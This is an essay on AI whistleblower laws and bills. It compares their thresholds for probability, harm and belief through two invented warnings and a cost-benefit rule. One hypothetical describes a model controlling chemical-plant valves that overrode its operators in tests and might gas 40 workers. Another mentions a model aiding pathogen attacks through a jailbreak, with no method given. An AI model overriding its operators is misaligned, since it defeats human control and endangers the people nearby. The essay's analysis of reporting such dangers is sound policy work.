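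*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care could help whistleblowers even if the bill never mentioned them, because releasing a model without reasonable safeguards might then breach federal law. An employee in California could then report the release under section 1102.5 without having to show that it fell into a category of danger.

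By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The top Democrat on his committee later published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

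Some groups that favour whistleblower protection do not treat it as a priority. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for Congress to act. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards, independent evaluations and room for stronger state laws. They listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserve attention. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

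## The same warnings tested under each wording

Whistleblowing laws differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which words decide whether a worker keeps her job. Applying each law to the same facts makes this easier to see. The table compares the main laws and the leading federal bill on AI whistleblowers.

| Law | Subject matter | Treatment of probability | Harm threshold | Belief test | Channel |
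|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | Violations, mismanagement, danger | Danger must be "substantial and specific" | None | Reasonable belief | Managers, officials or the press, except for some secrets |
| US nuclear (section 211) | Violations, and acts that serve the purposes of nuclear law | None stated | None | Reasonable belief | Employer or official proceedings |
| US aviation (AIR21) | Violations | The violation must be at least likely | None | Reasonable belief | Employer or federal government |
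| US listed companies (section 806) | Fraud and securities violations | The violation must be at least likely | None | Reasonable belief | Supervisor, federal agency or Congress |
| Britain (section 43B) | Crimes, breaches, danger | Danger must exist or be "likely" | None | Reasonable belief | Employer or official body; the press on stricter terms |
| EU directive | Breaches of EU law | The breach must be at least "very likely" | None | Reasonable grounds | Employer or authorities; the press on stricter terms |
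| California and Illinois AI laws | Violations, danger from catastrophic risk | Risk must be "foreseeable and material", danger "specific and substantial" | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Reasonable cause | Managers or officials |
| New York (section 740) | Violations, danger | "Substantial and specific" | None | Reasonable belief | Usually the employer first, then officials |
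| Illinois general law | Violations, danger | "Substantial and specific" | None | Good faith belief | Managers or officials |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to danger | "Substantial and specific" danger that AI "may pose" | None | Reasonable belief | Managers, officials or Congress |

None of these laws gives a figure for probability, although the FAA's guidance on aircraft design does. Most require the worker to have grounds for her belief but not to prove it.

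The laws differ on what has to be likely. In aviation, securities and EU law, it is the breach. Judges who apply the federal employees' statute consider the likelihood of the harm itself. British law refers to danger, which may or may not mean the same as harm.

### Two invented warnings

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer writes two warnings about models that customers already use. Her job makes her a covered employee, and as far as she knows, the company hasn't broken any rules.

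Warning A concerns a model that gives usable help with making a pathogen. She estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that an attack will kill 2,000 people in the next year, which comes to 10 expected deaths.

Warning B concerns a model that controls the valves at a chemical plant. In tests, it overrode its operators. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that within a year it will do so at the plant and fill a sealed building with gas, killing the 40 people who work there. That comes to 24 expected deaths. Nobody else would be seriously injured, and the damage would be far below $1 billion.

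| Wording | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|
| A "material" risk of more than 50 casualties | Protected if 0.5 per cent is material | Not protected |
| Harm must be more likely than not | Not protected | Protected |
| Both of these requirements together | Not protected | Not protected |
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Doubtful | Probably protected |
| Someone's safety "is being" endangered | Protected if 0.5 per cent is enough to be a danger | Protected |
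| At least 15 expected deaths | Not protected | Protected |
| Violations only | Not protected | Not protected |

California's *Labor Code section 1107* excludes warning B solely because too few people are at risk. The evaluator could raise her estimate from 60 per cent to 99 per cent and still have no protection under the catastrophic-risk category. Warning A easily passes the threshold, so its protection depends on whether the risk is "material". In securities law, materiality combines probability with magnitude, and under that reading a small chance of 2,000 deaths could well qualify. A California judge might instead ask whether the chance alone is large enough to matter. Even if the risk is material, the evaluator must also show reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger".

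The threshold excludes warning B only because the evaluator is sure that no more than 40 people could die. Suppose she notices that escaping gas would have a one in a hundred chance of reaching the canteen next door and killing 20 more people. The chance of more than 50 deaths is now 0.6 per cent. A judge who found the 0.5 per cent chance of the attack in warning A material would have to accept this one as well. The threshold therefore favours reporters who are vague about the worst case over those who have worked out an upper limit.

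British law can produce the opposite result if a tribunal follows *Kraus* and reads "likely" as more probable than not. Warning A is then unprotected, however many people might die, and protection for warning B depends on a tiny difference in the evaluator's estimate. She is protected if she puts the chance at 51 per cent (20.4 expected deaths) but not if she puts it at 49 per cent (19.6 expected deaths).

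But according to Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*, one of the precedents cited in *Kraus* used the phrase "pretty good chance", which could include 49 per cent. Warning B would meet the looser reading in *Boyle*, "could well happen", even more easily. Warning A probably would not meet it, although a 0.5 per cent chance of 2,000 deaths surely deserves the "sensible precautions" in the passage Thompsons quote.

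The evaluator might avoid the word "likely" by arguing that people's safety "is being" endangered now, since both models are already in use.

Warning B is strong under "substantial and specific danger" because the harm is probable and fairly close, and the evaluator can name the building and the people in it. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe under this phrase, so a toll of 40 should be no obstacle. Warning A is weaker because it has no known attacker, place or date, which makes it hard to show likelihood, the first of the *Chambers* factors.

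A 2025 Colorado bill left out "specific". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes it as protecting AI workers who report activities that "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security". The omission removes one of the obstacles to warning A, but "substantial" could describe the chance, the harm or the two combined. A 0.5 per cent chance is small, 2,000 deaths is a large harm, and the combined figure of 10 expected deaths is arguably substantial.

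A threshold of expected deaths, such as the 15 in the table, gives more consistent results. Any threshold low enough to protect warning A would also protect warning B, because B has more expected deaths. However, no worker can calculate expected deaths precisely enough to know whether her warning meets the threshold.

### Changing the motive and the evidence

The person reporting warning B could have different evidence or motives while the danger stays the same. She might have the test logs, or might have heard a rumour at lunch. She might be worried about the people at the plant, or might mainly want to embarrass a manager who blocked her promotion. In each case she sincerely believes what she says.

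| Evidence and motive | Good faith, meaning honesty | Good faith, meaning motive | Reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs, worried about the workers | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test logs, wants revenge | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Rumour, worried about the workers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Rumour, wants revenge | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Britain's law before 2013 protected only the worker in the top row, while its current law protects anyone with the logs. The Illinois general law might protect all four workers if judges take "good faith" to mean honesty. If judges follow *Street* instead, it would protect the worried worker with a rumour but not the vengeful worker with the logs. That would be perverse, because an investigator needs the logs.

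Evidence can also fall between a log and a rumour. *Whistling to no avail* (2018), an article on British law, describes the case of Anastasiou, a Western Union sales executive. He told an internal investigation that the company had about a 30 per cent chance of meeting a target it had given investors, unless it changed its approach. According to the article, the tribunal accepted this estimate as information because it drew on his experience, and the appeal judges agreed. An evaluator's estimate of 0.5 per cent could count as information for the same reason. But the case doesn't show that a 30 per cent risk is "likely" in British law, since Anastasiou was saying that the company would probably miss its target.

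Addleshaw Goddard's *Whistleblowing information and allegations* explains that a British report also needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to tend to show one of the listed wrongs. "The model isn't safe" may not meet this standard, but "the model overrode its operators in three of twenty tests" should.

People often leave details out of their first warning because they expect to explain them at a meeting. *Whistling to no avail* gives the example of a nurse who says a doctor is putting patients at risk, asks for an urgent talk and asks not to work with that doctor in the meantime. The article suggests that less information might be enough at this stage than after the meeting. This seems sensible for warning B as well, because the plant's workers would still be in the building if the evaluator took two weeks to perfect her memo.

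### What thirty whistleblowers knew

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers, including Walter Tamosaitis and John Barnett. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

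At least 90 per cent of these whistleblowers had what Beri and Baker call "complete" knowledge, meaning they understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily every detail. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was continuing. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone to someone outside it. A law that protects only internal or only external reports would leave many whistleblowers unprotected at some point. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases.

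At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons and at least 10 seemed to hold a grudge, so at least six seemed to have both motives. Under *Street*, a tribunal would have had to decide which motive was stronger in each of those cases.

The sample is small and contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower got a report through, so it can't show how often whistleblowers are right. People who raised false alarms, or whom everyone ignored, rarely appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it by also looking at colleagues who had stayed silent.

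Most of the cases also involved wrongdoing that had already begun, such as fraud, and only a fifth involved safety violations. An evaluator who puts a 0.5 per cent chance on an attack may understand her model thoroughly and still know little about whether anyone will misuse it. Legislators can't assume the evaluator will be as sure of her facts as the whistleblowers in the study were.

### When a report is worth protecting

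Protecting uncertain reports creates work, because somebody has to investigate them and many will be wrong. There is a simple rule for deciding when that work is worthwhile.

Suppose protection leads to *N* additional reports of the same kind. Each costs *C* to handle, whether it is right or wrong, so the total cost is *NC*. If a fraction *p* are right, and acting on a correct report averts a loss of *L*, the total benefit is *NpL*. Protection is worthwhile if *NpL* is greater than *NC*. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the rule for a single report:

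*p* × *L* > *C*

The chance that a report is right (*p*) times the loss it could avert (*L*) must exceed the cost of handling it (*C*), so *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*.

Warning A is "right" if the model gives usable help and 0.5 per cent is a fair estimate of the danger, whether or not the attack takes place. If so, the model creates 10 expected deaths. Suppose the company's response would halve that danger and officials value each life saved at $10 million. Then *L* is five lives, or $50 million. If a full investigation costs $200,000, the report is worth protecting as long as it has more than a 0.4 per cent chance, or one in 250, of being right.

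On the same assumptions, acting on warning B would avert 12 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $120 million. The warning would be worth investigating even if only one such report in 600 were right.

Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission give a rough idea of how low *p* might be when anyone can send a tip. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, or one for every 531 tips. This isn't a success rate, because a useful tip may earn no award and an award may relate to a tip from an earlier year. But if only one AI report in 531 were right, the expected benefit would be about $94,000 for a report like A and $226,000 for one like B. A full $200,000 investigation of each report would then be worthwhile for B but not for A.

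A sensible agency would not investigate every report fully. If an expert can read a report for $500, and one in 20 then needs a full investigation, the average cost per report falls to $10,500. Reports like A are then worth about nine times what they cost. Even if the expert mistakenly threw out half of the correct reports, reports like A would still be worth more than four times their cost. Handling costs are therefore a weak argument against protecting reports of improbable disasters, if the agency can sort them well.

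### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows the probabilities. If the real chance of the attack in warning A could be anywhere between 0.05 and 5 per cent, *L* could be anywhere between $5 million and $500 million. The report would then need a 4 per cent chance of being right at the lower value of *L* and a 0.04 per cent chance at the higher. That range is uncomfortably wide, but a report backed by good test results would probably pass at either end. However, like the materiality formula, the rule lets a worker with no evidence inflate *L* by imagining more deaths.

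The loss averted also depends on who receives the report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change what they do, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. If neither acts, *L* is zero however good the report is. This is a reason to give the agency more power, since narrowing the disclosure category wouldn't help.

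A report can also spread dangerous information. Suppose warning A has a 30 per cent chance of being right. A confidential report would avert 1.5 expected deaths. If the evaluator instead publishes the jailbreak, and this doubles the chance of an attack before the company can fix the model, publication adds 3 expected deaths and does more harm than good. A 1 per cent chance that the confidential report leaks adds only 0.03 expected deaths. In California, according to the text at Counsel Stack, officials who pass on covered employees' reports must "strongly consider" the risks to public safety, trade secrets and cybersecurity. But the Institute points out that the law doesn't require the outside channels to be confidential.

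Some workers will report for strategic reasons. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a report, then blame the dismissal on it. As more people do this, *p* falls. If it fell from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, warning A would still be worth $1.5 million, far more than a full investigation costs. At 0.3 per cent it would be worth $150,000, which is less than the investigation costs. A reasonable belief test helps because it removes protection from people who have no evidence for their claims.

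Mistaken reports can also hurt innocent people. If a mistaken accusation does $500,000 of damage to a manager's career, and 70 per cent of reports are mistaken, each report carries an additional expected cost of $350,000. For warning A, the total cost is still far below the $15 million benefit. But the public receives the benefit while the manager bears the damage, and a net benefit doesn't make that fair. Confidential inquiries and a chance to answer the accusation would help. The problem should be smaller for danger reports than for fraud reports, since an evaluator can report that a safeguard fails without accusing anyone.

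Beri and Baker also argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead an agency to punish a company that has done nothing wrong. If this happens regularly, companies have less reason to obey the rules.

### Making the wording easier to use

Legislators could reduce the guesswork in several ways.

**Listed indicators.** A law could list facts that a worker can observe, such as a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard against helping with weapons or a model that overrides its operator in a test, and treat each one as evidence of danger. The evaluator could then report both A and B without forecasting deaths. Since any list will miss new kinds of failure, legislators should also keep a general danger category, so that workers who report an unlisted danger are still protected, even if they are less sure of that protection beforehand.

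An agency can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California's Attorney General could include guidance in the yearly report on employees' warnings that *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires from January 2027. But the section requires only "anonymized and aggregated" information and excludes anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so a worker may learn how many warnings the office reviewed but not what any of them contained. The office could add invented examples, such as A and B, and explain how it would treat them. Judges wouldn't have to agree, so a worker who relied on the examples could still lose in court.

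Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have in-house technical experts or ready access to outside ones. They also want deadlines, and point to the EU directive, which gives recipients seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. They argue that people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen. The 30 cases offer some support for this, since at least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act.

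Experts can also help before a worker reports. Beri and Baker suggest an official advice body to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, already runs a service called Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. The service's answers have no legal force, but a legislature could treat a worker's belief as reasonable if an official expert had agreed with it. This would suit warning A, where the doubt is technical and a few weeks' delay may be tolerable. For warning B, the law would also have to protect a worker who couldn't wait for an answer.

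**Different thresholds for different channels.** British law already makes it easier to report to an employer than to a newspaper. An AI law could do the same:

| Channel | What the worker would need | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal hotline | An honest belief that there is a serious danger | Protected | Protected |
| Confidential government office | A reasonable belief that there is a serious danger | Protected | Protected |
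| Press or public | A reasonable belief that the danger is grave, and that other channels have failed or are too slow | Protected only if she leaves out the method and the other channels have failed | Protected if the plant keeps running and nobody acts |

None of these tiers has a casualty threshold. The cost rule supports this, because a confidential report takes few resources to handle and is unlikely to leak. The law would also have to forbid retaliation against everyone who meets the test for a given channel. California failed to do this when it opened its anonymous channel to anyone with an honest belief but protected only those with reasonable cause.

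The top of the scale is more controversial. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect some public disclosures but would exclude classified information. That exclusion wouldn't cover most of what makes warning A hazardous, because a private company's jailbreak results are not normally classified. A better exclusion would cover any detail that would help someone cause the harm.

In a best-practice guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch, who wrote that proposal with two others, advise against protecting public disclosure. They overstate the case in calling such protection unprecedented in the United States, because federal employees already have it, as Chambers's victory in the case over her remarks to a reporter showed (*Court backs prominent whistleblower* recounts the ruling). Extending it to employees of private companies would be a much bigger step, and it makes sense to attach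 conditions.

Those conditions shouldn't depend on the size of the disaster alone. Warning A describes a danger to fifty times as many people as warning B, but publishing its details could make an attack more likely. Telling the forty people at the chemical plant about the valves would let them leave the building and would give an attacker very little help.
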